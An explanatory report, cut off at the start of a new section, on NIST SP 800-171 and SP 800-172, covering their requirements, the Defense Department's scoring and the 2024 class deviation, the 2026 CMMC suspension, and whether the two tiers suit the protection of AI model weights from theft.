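# NIST SP 800-171 and SP 800-172: two tiers of security requirements, and whether they fit the protection of AI model weights

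## What are SP 800-171 and SP 800-172, and who has to follow them?

SP 800-171 and SP 800-172 are two sets of computer-security requirements for organizations outside the US government that keep sensitive but unclassified government information on their own systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, publishes both in its Special Publication (SP) series. SP 800-171 is the baseline, and in 2019 NIST said that over 60,000 defense contractors had to implement it. SP 800-172 adds requirements for the few programs that skilled and patient intruders, typically working for states, are likely to target.

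### Government information on other people's computers

Federal agencies rely on outside organizations for much of their work. In *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues (2021) mention companies that process security clearances and health data, provide email and cloud services, and develop satellites and weapons. Agencies also share information with state and local governments, universities and independent research organizations. Much of this work requires agency information, so copies of it accumulate on computers that agencies don't run.

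An agency that gives a file to a contractor still has a duty to protect it. Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations*, assume that the information has the same value wherever it is stored, and conclude that the nonfederal system needs a similar level of protection. An intruder who wants the drawings of a weapon component can take them from either the supplier's file server or the agency's, and will presumably try whichever is easier.

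The government calls this material controlled unclassified information (CUI). Information counts as CUI if it is unclassified and a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires its holders to safeguard it or restrict its distribution. Classified information falls under separate rules. CUI ranges from people's names and Social Security numbers to critical defense information. Executive Order 13556 set up a common program for CUI to fix inconsistent markings, inadequate safeguards and needless restrictions. The National Archives and Records Administration oversees the program and keeps a registry of the approved categories.

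The definition also requires that the government create or possess the information, or that someone else do so for the government or on its behalf. This limit comes from the federal regulation, which the Defense Department (the current administration calls it the Department of War) quotes on its contractor certification page. A company's own trade secret does not become CUI just by being valuable.

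Deciding what counts as CUI can be difficult in practice. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that Allison Giddens, co-owner of the precision manufacturer Win-Tech, told a congressional hearing on 18 November 2026 that nobody can neatly split or redact an engineering drawing without removing details a subcontractor needs. Witnesses also complained that inconsistent markings can lead companies to secure entire packages of data, and the systems that handle them, when only a small part needs protection.

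NIST counts a system as federal if an executive agency, or a contractor or other organization acting on its behalf, uses or operates it. Every other system is nonfederal. Ownership doesn't determine which kind a system is. A company that runs a benefits database on behalf of an agency operates a federal system and must meet the requirements of the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. The same company's office network, where its engineers keep CUI they need for a different contract, is a nonfederal system, for which SP 800-171 is the relevant document.

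### How the two documents stack

Both documents derive from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which range from password rules to staff screening. No single system needs the whole catalogue, so NIST also publishes baselines, which are sets of controls matched to the harm a compromise would do. The moderate baseline is for systems whose compromise would have a serious, but not severe or catastrophic, effect. The federal CUI regulation places CUI at moderate or above for confidentiality. NIST therefore started from the moderate baseline when it wrote SP 800-171 and removed some controls, a process it calls tailoring.

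This grading considers the damage from a breach but not who might attempt one. According to Ross and colleagues, NIST did not design the requirements of SP 800-171 to address the attackers it calls the advanced persistent threat. The enhanced requirements of SP 800-172 are meant to fill that gap. One of them, for example, calls for decoys, which are components that exist only to attract attackers so that defenders can detect and study them.

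A contractor subject to SP 800-172, the enhanced tier, also has to meet SP 800-171. In *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, the last public draft before the current edition, Ross and Pillitteri (2025) list among their assumptions that the organization has already satisfied SP 800-171. SP 800-171 concentrates on confidentiality, which means keeping information from people who should not see it. SP 800-172 also addresses integrity and availability, so it covers intruders who alter information or make it inaccessible.

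### What NIST means by an advanced persistent threat

NIST defines "advanced persistent threat" (APT), a term that security companies use loosely, often to mean a hacking group that works for a government. Each part of NIST's definition matters to the purpose of SP 800-172.

The definition refers to an "adversary or adversarial group", without naming a country or requiring that a government back the group. In practice, NIST has states in mind. The headline of its February 2021 announcement of SP 800-172 mentioned state-sponsored hackers. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), gives China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as examples of states generally associated with such groups.

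An APT has "the expertise and resources that allow it to create opportunities", so it can create its own way into a system, while a common criminal looks for one that somebody forgot to update. It uses "multiple attack vectors, including cyber, physical, and deception", which means that it may break into the network, get into the building, fool an employee, or combine these methods. A company that defends only its network has not addressed physical attacks or deception.

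According to NIST, the intruder establishes a foothold in the target's infrastructure in order to copy information out, to undermine or impede a critical part of a mission or program, or to put itself in a position to do either later. Because of that last goal, an intruder may have succeeded before it steals or damages anything.

The rest of the definition describes the behavior that makes the APT "persistent". The APT pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period, adapts to the defenders' efforts, and is determined to maintain the "level of interaction" its objectives require. Many criminals will move to an easier victim when an attack becomes harder, but on this definition the APT will look for another way in. The 2025 draft by Ross and Pillitteri adds that the APT tries to avoid detection and extends the footholds it establishes.

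The definition sets no budget, team size or minimum level of technique, so a competent regional intelligence service and the best-funded operation in the world both qualify. That may not matter much for a procurement document, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know which attackers a system built to SP 800-172 could withstand.

### Where the legal force comes from

Neither document binds a company by itself. NIST recommends the requirements and intends agencies to write them into contracts, grants and other agreements. Anyone else may adopt them voluntarily, as Ron Ross, one of the NIST authors, encouraged in 2019 when he said that "everyone has high value assets".

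The main contract term that imposes the baseline is clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Defense Department's procurement rules. DFARS clause 7012, as contractors call it, requires them to implement SP 800-171 on systems that hold "covered defense information", the clause's term for the CUI that defense contracts involve. Under a solicitation provision reproduced in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a company that submits an offer represents that it will implement SP 800-171. The ordinary text of the clause requires the version in effect when the department issues the solicitation. However, a class deviation, which changes how a clause applies without amending the regulation, currently holds contractors to Revision 2, according to ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident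 Reporting*.

The enhanced tier has no standing clause of this kind. An agency must decide that a program is critical or that an asset is high value, then choose which enhanced requirements to put into the agreement. Holding a particular category of CUI does not trigger them. NIST does not expect any agency to choose all of them, and it offers no guidance on which programs should count. The Defense Department calls a program critical if it adds major capabilities and makes missions much more effective, or if it keeps an essential system useful for longer than expected. Ross expected the requirements to apply to only "a small percentage of programs and assets". Under the current edition, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), the requirements still apply only when an agency selects them.

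The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors meet the security terms of their contracts. It has three levels. Level 1 is for companies that hold only federal contract information, which is non-public information that the government provides or a contractor generates under a contract. These companies assess themselves every year against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 is for companies that hold CUI and covers the 110 requirements of SP 800-171 Revision 2, with an assessment every three years and an annual affirmation of compliance in between. For Level 3, according to the Wiley Rein alert, a contractor must already hold a Level 2 certification, implement 24 requirements from the 2021 edition of SP 800-172, the second tier, and pass an assessment by a government team, the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center.

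Most of that checking is now on hold. The program began in November 2025 with self-assessments. Level 2 certifications were due to follow in November 2026 and Level 3 in 2027, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. On 13 July 2026 the Defense Department suspended these later phases, blaming "prohibitive compliance costs" in its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). The head of a five-person company told the November hearing that he had been quoted almost $200,000 to get his firm through Level 2 with an outside assessor, including preparation and repairs. A memo of 3 September told contracting officers to remove third-party assessments from their requirements. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that a task force had since outlined short- and medium-term steps for the program.

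Clause 7012 still applies during the pause, and the department says it will enforce Revision 2 through self-assessments and selected government-led assessments. During the pause, CMMC can require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, so no defense-wide certification covers SP 800-172, the enhanced tier. Agencies can still write its requirements into individual contracts.

### The documents in order

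The numbering misleads newcomers, because SP 800-172 went straight from its first edition to Revision 3.

- 2015: NIST publishes the first SP 800-171.
- June 2019: NIST releases a draft supplement with 32 enhanced requirements, under the number SP 800-171B.
- February 2021: the supplement appears in final form as SP 800-172.
- May 2024: NIST issues Revision 3 of SP 800-171, with a new structure that follows SP 800-53 more closely.
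- 13 May 2026: NIST issues Revision 3 of SP 800-172, and skips two numbers so that the pair match.

### Model weights, an asset that neither standard had in view

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large language model has billions of them, and training adjusts them until the model performs well. They are stored in files like other data, so anyone who copies the files can run the model on suitable hardware without paying to train it and without the developer's consent.

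NIST wrote both standards to protect CUI, not model weights. A company that trains weights for its own products generally does not create or possess them on the government's behalf, so the contract clauses described above do not apply to those weights unless a government agreement covers them.

The situation is similar, though. A private organization's computers hold something whose theft could harm the country, and the possible thieves include both criminals and foreign intelligence services. For CUI, NIST set a baseline for everyone and a supplement for the information that states are likely to want. Would a baseline against ordinary attackers and a supplement against states also suit model weights?

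It is unclear whether the two tiers fit model weights, because they rest on assumptions about CUI. One is that agencies can identify in advance which information an APT will pursue, and that it is a small share of the total. That is plausible for tens of thousands of contractors, most of whom hold nothing that a foreign intelligence service would spend years trying to get. But an AI developer's weights may be worth more to an intruder than everything else on its network, in which case SP 800-172 becomes the more important tier. The moderate baseline is also designed for information whose compromise would be serious but not catastrophic, and whether that describes weights depends on what the model can do.

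## What does SP 800-171 require, and which attacks does it stop?

Revision 2 of SP 800-171, the version that binds defense contractors, has 110 requirements in 14 families. NIST published it in February 2020 but had settled the list of requirements by mid-2018. In the 2019 draft of Revision 2, Ross and Pillitteri made minor edits to the opening chapters and did not change the requirements. The law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts, in *NIST Announces and Seeks Public Comment on 800-171 Update and Related Documents* (2019), counted the same 110 requirements in Revision 1.

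Most requirements are one sentence long and leave the details to the contractor. The full text of one is "Limit unsuccessful logon attempts", and another is "Identify, report, and correct system flaws in a timely manner". Neither specifies a number, so a company that locks an account after five wrong passwords and one that allows fifty can both argue that they comply.

Assessors apply the requirements more strictly than their short wording suggests. The Defense Department's *CMMC Assessment Guide Level 2* (2024) devotes about 250 pages to the 110 requirements. Under the eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, each requirement has several objectives, and a company that misses one objective fails the whole requirement. Draft policies and working papers don't count as evidence.

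### The 14 families, by what they do

The Defense Department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Model Overview* (2024) reprints the full list. Grouped by purpose, the families look like this:

| Purpose | Families and number of requirements | An example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling who gets in | Access control (22), identification and authentication (11), physical protection (6), personnel security (2) | Escort visitors and monitor what they do |
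| Recording what happens | Audit and accountability (9) | Trace every action to an individual user |
| Keeping machines in order | Configuration management (9), system and information integrity (7), maintenance (6), risk assessment (3) | Disable programs and network ports that nobody needs |
| Protecting data in storage and in transit | System and communications protection (16), media protection (9) | Wipe or destroy drives before disposal |
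| Preparing people and responding | Security assessment (4), awareness and training (3), incident response (3) | Test the company's ability to respond to an incident |

The largest group, with 41 requirements, controls who gets in. Two of its ideas matter throughout the rest of the list. Multifactor authentication requires users to prove their identity with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a physical token. Least privilege limits each account's access to what its owner's job requires.

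Under the recording requirements, a company must keep logs, protect them from tampering and compare them for signs of unusual activity. The configuration requirements start with an inventory, since a company can't secure a server it has forgotten about. They also cover security settings, approval of changes and which software may run. The company must also scan its systems for known vulnerabilities and fix them.

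A contractor must encrypt CUI on laptops and phones. It must also encrypt CUI sent over a network or carried on a portable drive, unless physical safeguards protect it. When it uses encryption to keep CUI confidential, it must use products validated against a federal cryptographic standard. Other requirements cover network boundaries, including one to block all traffic except what the contractor has chosen to allow.

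Many of the 110 requirements address lost laptops, discarded drives, unescorted visitors and USB sticks with no known owner, and have little to do with hackers. These are ordinary ways to lose a document, and a company that meets the requirements has dealt with most of them.

### How NIST made the list

NIST drew the "basic" requirements from FIPS 200, a short standard that sets minimum security requirements for federal systems in general terms. It drew the more specific "derived" requirements from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53. In the configuration family, for instance, a basic requirement is to establish and enforce security settings, and a derived one is to control which software may run.

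Revision 1 (Ross, Viscuso and colleagues, 2016) lists three kinds of material that NIST removed at the time: anything that was uniquely a federal responsibility, anything not directly related to the confidentiality of CUI, and anything NIST expected private organizations to do routinely without being told.

The second ground removed much that a company would want for its own sake. The contingency planning family, which covers keeping systems running through a disruption, was cut to a single requirement to keep backups confidential. Contractors have a general duty to prepare for recovery from incidents, but they don't have to make backups or check that they can restore them. The baseline therefore barely addresses the weakness that criminals exploit when they lock up a company's files and demand a ransom. The emphasis on confidentiality better suits an AI developer worried about theft, since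 a thief only needs to copy the weights. It is less suited to preventing tampering, although NIST points out that many mechanisms protect both confidentiality and integrity.

NIST also removed the family on acquiring systems and services, except for a requirement to follow sound engineering principles, so the baseline doesn't require companies to assess their hardware and software suppliers. NIST kept only one part of the planning family, the system security plan, which describes the system's boundaries and how the company meets each requirement.

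The third ground is the most questionable because it assumes that companies already have security policies and procedures, which NIST therefore did not require. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that its requirements are only a subset of what a comprehensive security program needs, and that the strength of such a program depends on how well the organization handles the unspecified part. The assumption is reasonable for a large aerospace firm with a security department, but much less so for a machine shop with no professional IT staff.

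### A criminal steals a set of drawings

Suppose a criminal sends the same email to staff at several hundred small manufacturers. One recipient works at a 40-person shop that makes parts for the Defense Department and keeps the drawings on a file server in its main office network. The requirements apply only to components that handle CUI or protect those that do, but this shop has no separate enclave, so it has to treat the whole office network as covered.

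The Defense Department's scoring rule roughly reflects how seriously it takes each gap. A company starts at 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it fails. It loses five if the failure could lead to significant exploitation of the network or to the theft of CUI.

The email links to a copy of the shop's login page, and an estimator types in her password. Training should have made her suspicious, and a shop loses five points if it fails to inform users about security risks. But training only makes such mistakes less likely, and the criminal needs to fool only one person. The shop's malware scanner can't catch the attack because she downloaded no file. None of the 110 requirements mentions phishing or email filtering by name.

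The criminal then enters the password on the shop's remote-access portal. Most of the password rules don't help, because she has given him the password. It doesn't matter that it is long, that she has never used it before or that the shop stores it in encrypted form. The limit on failed logins doesn't help either, since he gets it right the first time. Multifactor authentication, which the shop must use for all network access, including by ordinary staff, should stop him if he has only the password.

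This is one of two requirements for which the rule gives partial credit. A company with no multifactor authentication loses five points, and one that has it only for remote users and administrators loses three. In this example, the partial version would still stop the criminal, because he is logging in remotely. It would not stop him if he had first installed malware on the estimator's computer and was using her account from inside the office. Even full compliance might not stop him, because some forms of multifactor authentication rely on a short code, which a fake login page can ask for and pass on within seconds. The requirement allows a variety of methods without giving preference to those that resist this attack.

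If the shop never turned on multifactor authentication, the criminal can log in as the estimator and look for the file server. Under least privilege, her account should open only the folders she needs for her job. If she prices jobs from the drawings, those folders include the drawings he wants, and least privilege only limits how much else he can take. If the shop lets every account read the whole server, which is convenient and common in small offices, he can take everything on it.

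If her account can't reach the drawings, he may look for an unpatched flaw in the server. SP 800-171 requires the shop to scan for vulnerabilities, correct flaws, disable unneeded services and control traffic at important internal boundaries. The scoring is a little odd, because a company loses five points for failing to scan but only one for failing to fix what the scan finds. A separate five-point requirement to correct system flaws overlaps with much of the second, so a company that ignores its scan results still risks a large deduction. But the standard calls for "timely" correction without setting a number of days, and each week the shop takes gives the criminal more time to exploit the flaw.

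He now packs the drawings into an archive and uploads it to a rented server. Encryption protects data on a stolen laptop or in intercepted traffic, but it does not stop him, because the file server decrypts documents for anyone who logs in with a valid account. Controls at the network boundary are more likely to stop him. A shop that blocks outbound traffic by default may prevent the upload, unless he uses a web service that the staff also use. Monitoring outgoing traffic should reveal an unusually large transfer from an estimator's account late at night.

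Partial compliance is most damaging at this last step. The shop may meet the requirement to create logs even though nobody reads them. Reviewing and correlating logs is a separate five-point requirement, and it takes staff time every week. If the shop skips it, the logs will help investigators reconstruct the theft but won't interrupt it. Once somebody notices the intrusion, the incident-handling requirements call for the company to contain it, recover and report it, but by then the drawings may be gone.

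### What the scores can and cannot tell

According to the rule's lists, a contractor can lose five points for each of 44 unmet requirements out of the 110, and loses three for each of another 14 and one for each of another 51. The remaining requirement, the system security plan, has no point value because an assessor can't complete the assessment without it. Scores therefore run from −203 to 110. According to the Defense Department's *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*, 88 is the lowest passing score, and contractors must fully meet the critical requirements whatever their total.

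These weights are the department's judgments, not measurements, of how much harm a gap could do, and the rule cites no breach records or insurance claims to support them. A rise in score from 88 to 105 means a contractor has closed gaps the department considers important, but it doesn't measure how much less likely a theft has become.

Adding up points is also an awkward way to represent an attack that proceeds in steps. A shop that meets every requirement except multifactor authentication scores 105, while one that fails fifteen one-point requirements scores 95. Yet the criminal in the example would easily get into the first shop, and the second would probably have stopped him at the login page. This is one reason to have a list of critical requirements as well as a total.

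The example is an argument from how the attack works. It supports a fairly confident claim that requiring a second factor stops the use of a stolen password, because a thief who lacks that factor can't complete the login. The support for training and monitoring is much weaker, because those measures depend on how alert people are on a particular day. The example doesn't show what percentage of intrusions a compliant company avoids. Estimating that would require comparing break-ins at companies with and without each measure, and adjusting for the tendency of companies that adopt one measure to be more careful in general.

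### Why the baseline is not enough against an APT

NIST acknowledged in *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) that the baseline requirements "are not designed to address the APT" (advanced persistent threat). They still hinder such an attacker, since a foreign intelligence service that begins with a phished password faces the same login page as a criminal. But several assumptions that hold reasonably well against criminals fail against an APT.

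One assumption is that somebody has seen the attack before. Vulnerability scanners look for known flaws, malware scanners depend heavily on updates about malicious code already found elsewhere, and security alerts describe problems already reported. These defenses work well against criminals who reuse familiar tools on many victims. But NIST's definition of an APT includes the ability to create its own opportunities. If the intruder has found a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, there is no patch to install, so a fully updated company can still be exposed.

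The baseline also relies heavily on employees and suppliers being trustworthy. It requires companies to screen employees before giving them access, and to protect systems when someone leaves or transfers. It doesn't require companies to act on worrying information that emerges about an employee in between, a requirement the Defense Department added at CMMC Level 3. The requirement to separate duties is meant to reduce the risk of malicious activity "without collusion", so it is designed for a wrongdoer who acts alone. An APT that uses deception and physical access as well as hacking can recruit an employee or trick two of them. It can also tamper with a product before the company buys it, and the baseline doesn't include supplier checks.

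The requirements can also leave gaps that a patient intruder could find. Many call for periodic work, such as scanning, assessing risks and reviewing the company's own controls. The scoring rule counts a requirement with a temporary deficiency as met if the company has a plan to fix it and can show progress. It also accepts enduring exceptions described in the system security plan. NIST gives computer-controlled machine tools as an example of equipment that may not be able to meet every requirement. These allowances are sensible because no working factory could operate without them. But an intruder who watches a shop for two years has a good chance of finding a gap that stays open for six weeks, which a criminal who tries once will probably miss. An old milling machine with a permanent exception would be there throughout those two years.

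Detection has the same problem. The baseline requires monitoring, but not around-the-clock watch or searches for intruders who haven't set off an alarm. It requires companies to keep logs only to the extent they need them for monitoring and investigation. In the machine shop, the clue was the large upload at night. A patient intruder could take a few drawings a week during office hours, through an account that opens those drawings every day, and leave very little for the shop to notice.

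Finally, the requirements cover only the systems that hold or protect CUI, on the assumption that the important part of an attack will happen there. NIST allows contractors to confine CUI to an enclave because doing so is cheaper, and it considers this adequate for the baseline. But an intruder can start outside the enclave, on an employee's home computer or in a supplier's email account, and wait for someone to carry a password or a file across the boundary.

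## What did Revision 3 of SP 800-171 change, and why does the Defense Department still enforce Revision 2?

NIST published Revision 3 of SP 800-171 in May 2024 to replace Revision 2, but the Defense Department still holds its contractors to the older version. Its stated reasons concern timing, not the content of the new requirements.

Revision 3 has 97 requirements where Revision 2 had 110, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes, and it sorts them into 17 families instead of 14. More changed than the totals show. NIST kept the old numbering but marked 33 of the 110 numbers as withdrawn and added 20 new ones.

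### A shorter list with more in it

Revision 3 drops the distinction between basic and derived requirements. It starts from the current moderate baseline, from Revision 5 of SP 800-53, and stays close to its wording, so a company that already works with SP 800-53 can now match each requirement to the controls behind it.

Revision 3 merged many of the withdrawn requirements into others. For example, Revision 2 has one requirement for CUI that travels over a network and another for CUI in storage. Revision 3 covers both in requirement 03.13.08 and leaves the storage requirement's number vacant. This shortens the list but doesn't reduce the contractor's work, and may add to it. Revision 2 required contractors to keep stored CUI confidential without specifying how, while the sources for the merged requirement include the SP 800-53 control on encrypting stored data.

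Revision 3 expanded other requirements. The first requirement in Revision 2 is a single sentence that limits access to authorized users, processes and devices. Revision 3 replaces it with an account management requirement that has eight lettered parts. For example, a contractor must disable an account when it expires, when it no longer belongs to anyone, or when the company discovers significant risks associated with its user. NIST explains that these include cases where reliable evidence shows that the user intends to cause harm, or that an adversary will cause harm through them. Revision 3 also requires contractors to define when they will rescreen staff, which helps close the gap that Revision 2 leaves after hiring.

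Revision 3 removed some duties, including the general requirement to perform routine maintenance, which NIST decided is not directly related to confidentiality. The rules on maintenance tools and personnel remain.

The three new families cover planning, the acquisition of systems and services, and supply chain risk. They contain nine requirements. NIST moved two of these, on the system security plan and sound engineering principles, from other families. Most of the rest fill gaps in Revision 2. Contractors must deal with components that their makers no longer support, set security requirements for outside service providers, and plan for risks from suppliers. The risk assessment requirement now also covers the supply chain.

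According to NIST's FAQ, Revision 3 no longer excludes controls because companies are expected to carry them out unprompted. Its planning family requires a machine shop, for example, to write the security policies and procedures that NIST once assumed it had.

Revision 3 is still a baseline, and several weaknesses of the older text remain. NIST again left out almost all contingency planning, so contractors still don't have to test whether they can restore their files. It also left out automated real-time analysis of monitoring data and system-generated alerts, because it judged that neither relates directly to confidentiality. That is strange, since a company may learn from an alert that its drawings are leaving the network. The new supply chain family adds paperwork but doesn't require contractors to inspect components or check that they are genuine, so equipment that a state tampered with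 before delivery could still go unexamined.

### Blanks for somebody to fill in

Revision 3 replaces much of Revision 2's vague wording with organization-defined parameters, which are blanks that an agency or the contractor must fill in. About half of the 97 requirements have at least one, and NIST's appendix lists about 80 in total. The requirement to limit failed logins now has blanks for the number of attempts and the period in which they occur, and a choice of responses, such as locking the account or notifying an administrator. The requirement to correct flaws has a blank for a time limit, where Revision 2 had only the word "timely".

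NIST doesn't set any of the values. A federal agency may set them, alone or with other agencies, and the contractor must set any that remain. Once set, a value becomes part of the requirement. A contractor that commits to installing updates within 30 days and takes 45 has clearly failed the requirement, whereas under Revision 2 it could argue that 45 days was timely.

The cryptography requirement shows how much a blank can change a rule. Revision 2 requires contractors to use products validated against a federal standard when they use encryption to keep CUI confidential. Revision 3 instead requires "the following types of cryptography", followed by a blank. If an agency fills it with "FIPS-validated cryptography", the Revision 2 rule still applies. If no agency fills it, the contractor chooses. NIST still recommends validated products, but only in the non-binding discussion below the requirement.

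NIST justifies the blanks on the grounds that organizations differ in their missions, operating environments and tolerance for risk. A university that shares health data and a company that makes missile parts may reasonably need different deadlines for closing a former employee's account. But a contractor has an incentive to choose values it already meets. A company that usually takes three months to install updates can write three months into the blank and comply from the first day.

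Values from different agencies can also conflict. If one agency gives contractors a day to close an account and another gives them a week, a company that works for both can follow the shorter deadline. But if two agencies require different configuration settings for the same kind of server, and neither setting is stricter, the company might need a separate enclave for each agency. Agencies could avoid this by agreeing on common values, which NIST allows but doesn't require.

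In April 2025, the Defense Department issued a memorandum with its own values for Revision 3. Revision 2 still binds its contractors, so the memorandum helps them plan for a change the department has not yet ordered.

An organization that adopts Revision 3 voluntarily, as an AI developer might to protect its model weights, has no government agency to choose the values, so it would have to fill in every blank itself. Outsiders would learn fairly little from its claim to meet Revision 3 unless it also published those values.

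### How a contract clause turned publication into a deadline

The ordinary text of DFARS clause 7012 requires the version of SP 800-171 "in effect at the time the solicitation is issued", as the law firm Morrison Foerster quotes it, or another version that the contracting officer authorizes. The clause doesn't give a revision number, and the department took it to mean the most current revision, according to Crowell & Moring's *“Miss Me with Rev. 3,” Says DoD* (2024).

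The wording caused little trouble for four years because Revision 2 had been current since February 2020. But in the spring of 2024, NIST was about to finish Revision 3. Morrison Foerster explains that the ordinary clause would have required contractors to implement it immediately for any solicitation that followed. A supplier that bid in June would have had a few weeks to rewrite its security plan, fill in the blanks in the new requirements and start assessing its own suppliers. Contracting officers could have authorized the older version, but only one procurement at a time.

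The wording also gave NIST unusual power for an agency that publishes recommendations. By releasing a new edition, it could change the obligations of tens of thousands of companies whose contracts the Defense Department manages. *Not So Fast, NIST* (2024), a law-firm alert, describes the department's response as an attempt to "retake control" over the requirements in its own contracts.

That response was Class Deviation 2024-O0013, which the department issued on 2 May 2024. It took effect immediately and required contracting officers to use a substitute clause that specifies Revision 2. NIST published the final Revision 3 12 days later, on 14 May, according to the law firm Clark Hill. The deviation has no end date, so Revision 2 applies until the department rescinds the deviation (Mondaq, 2024).

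The department said it wanted to "provide industry time for a more deliberate transition". According to Clark Hill, it also wanted time to align its own supporting mechanisms. Contractors welcomed the delay. Lockheed Martin's *Cyber DFARS, NIST SP 800-171 and DOD’s “Just-in-Time” Class Deviation* (2024) calls the move to Revision 3 "a significant undertaking for the industry". Lockheed Martin has an obvious interest in a slower timetable, but it also has a large security staff, so a 40-person supplier would presumably find the change harder.

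CMMC was still a proposed rule in May 2024, and the proposal specified Revision 2. *Crisis Averted*, published by Summit 7, a company that sells compliance services, points out that contractors would have had to implement Revision 3 to satisfy clause 7012 while maintaining Revision 2 to pass a CMMC assessment. A grace period of 6, 12 or 18 months would only have postponed the problem until the department rewrote the CMMC rule.

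The department finalized the CMMC rule in October 2024 with Revision 2 still in it. If it rescinded the class deviation without amending that rule, new solicitations would require Revision 3 under clause 7012 and Revision 2 under CMMC. To move contractors to Revision 3 without this conflict, the department has to rescind the deviation and amend the rule, and amending a regulation takes much longer than issuing a memorandum.

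### What the older text costs

The delay in enforcing Revision 3 matters little for the most common kind of theft, which uses stolen passwords, because both versions require multifactor authentication for ordinary and administrative accounts. Its effect on patching is less clear. Revision 3's firm deadline should shorten the time that known flaws stay open, but only if whoever sets the deadline chooses a short one.

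The gaps in Revision 2's coverage of suppliers, unsupported components and current employees are more useful to a patient intruder. A company can address all of these voluntarily, and many large contractors probably do. Small suppliers are the least likely to do so, and the department cites the burden on them as a reason for caution.

NIST revised SP 800-172 in May 2026 to match Revision 3 of SP 800-171, but the Defense Department still refers to Revision 2 of SP 800-171 and the 2021 edition of SP 800-172. NIST designed the two older editions to work together, as it did the two newer ones, so contractors don't face a contradiction, but they prepare for assessments against texts that NIST has replaced.

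### Other agencies move to Revision 3

Other parts of the government have started moving to Revision 3. In January 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and property for much of the government, issued a guide that requires Revision 3 for CUI on its contractors' systems. In June 2026 the government proposed a CUI rule for the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs procurement across federal agencies. The proposed rule also specifies Revision 3, but it won't be binding until the government makes it final.

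The class deviation therefore prevented conflicting requirements within the Defense Department but not between agencies. A company that holds CUI for both GSA and the Defense Department already has to account for two versions. Because they overlap heavily, one system could satisfy both, but the company would need to track the requirements that appear in only one and keep evidence for each. If the proposed federal rule becomes final in its current form, more companies will face this, and the Defense Department will find it harder to justify staying with Revision 2.

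### The 2026 suspension of CMMC

The suspension of CMMC's later phases in July 2026 determines who verifies that a contractor complies. It is separate from the delay of Revision 3, because the 2024 class deviation determines which revision applies.

On 13 July, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, and its under secretary responsible for acquisition each issued a memorandum. According to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026), the memoranda placed all pending and future milestones "in abeyance until further notice".

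MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* (2026) quotes Davies giving three reasons: compliance costs, a severe shortage of outside assessors, and complex regulatory timelines. She said that together these were driving small businesses and new entrants away from defense contracts. MeriTalk also reports that the department cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself.

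If those estimates describe similar businesses, they suggest that the suspension saves a company about $205,000, or roughly a third of the total, by dropping the outside assessor. Most of the cost remains, presumably because the company has to put the requirements in place whoever checks them.

A task force spent 60 days reviewing the program. The department received more than 1,100 written responses totaling over 10,000 pages. Davies said more than half of the respondents favored a pause and some degree of reform. That figure is weak evidence about whether certification improves security, because companies that would have to pay for it had good reason to respond. Outside assessors, who earn money from certification, raised the opposite concern and wondered how they would show that the defense industry follows federal policy.

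The first of two conclusions Davies drew from the responses was that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment checks a company at one point in time. She wants something more dynamic, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Her criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the remaining self-assessments, which also lack an independent check.

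She also concluded that CMMC doesn't address how to make a manufacturing line resilient to attack. Adopting Revision 3 wouldn't solve this, because it also focuses on confidentiality. A factory could meet all 97 requirements and still have no tested way to restart its machines.

The 3 September memo, another class deviation, required contracting officers to apply the pause to both active solicitations and existing contracts. The task force outlined its next steps in October. At a congressional hearing in November, a small-business witness quoted by MeriTalk said the task force had concluded that clearer marking of CUI has the greatest potential to reduce the number of companies that bear these costs. With clearer marking, the same requirements would apply to fewer companies.

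The government can still penalize contractors during the pause. On 3 November the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, two related aerospace contractors. It had accused them of violating the False Claims Act, which makes companies liable for knowingly submitting false claims for government money. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the allegations included missing security plans, controls the companies had not fully implemented, and inaccurate assessments, and that the government identified no specific breach. The settlement did not prove the allegations. It gives other contractors a financial reason to score themselves honestly, although the alleged conduct began in January 2018, almost nine years before the settlement.

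As of December 2026, there is no sign that the department has rescinded the 2024 deviation. In September it still described Revision 2 as the text it would enforce during the pause. National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation* (2026) lists the topics on which the department sought industry's views in July. Most concern costs, self-assessment and the use of commercial security tools, and none concerns a move to Revision 3.

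## Why was a second tier written, and why only for high-value programs?

NIST wrote the second tier because the Defense Department asked for more guidance. In June 2019 NIST said the department had made the request because critical programs and high value assets, such as weapons systems, had suffered "an ongoing barrage of serious cyberattacks" in recent years.

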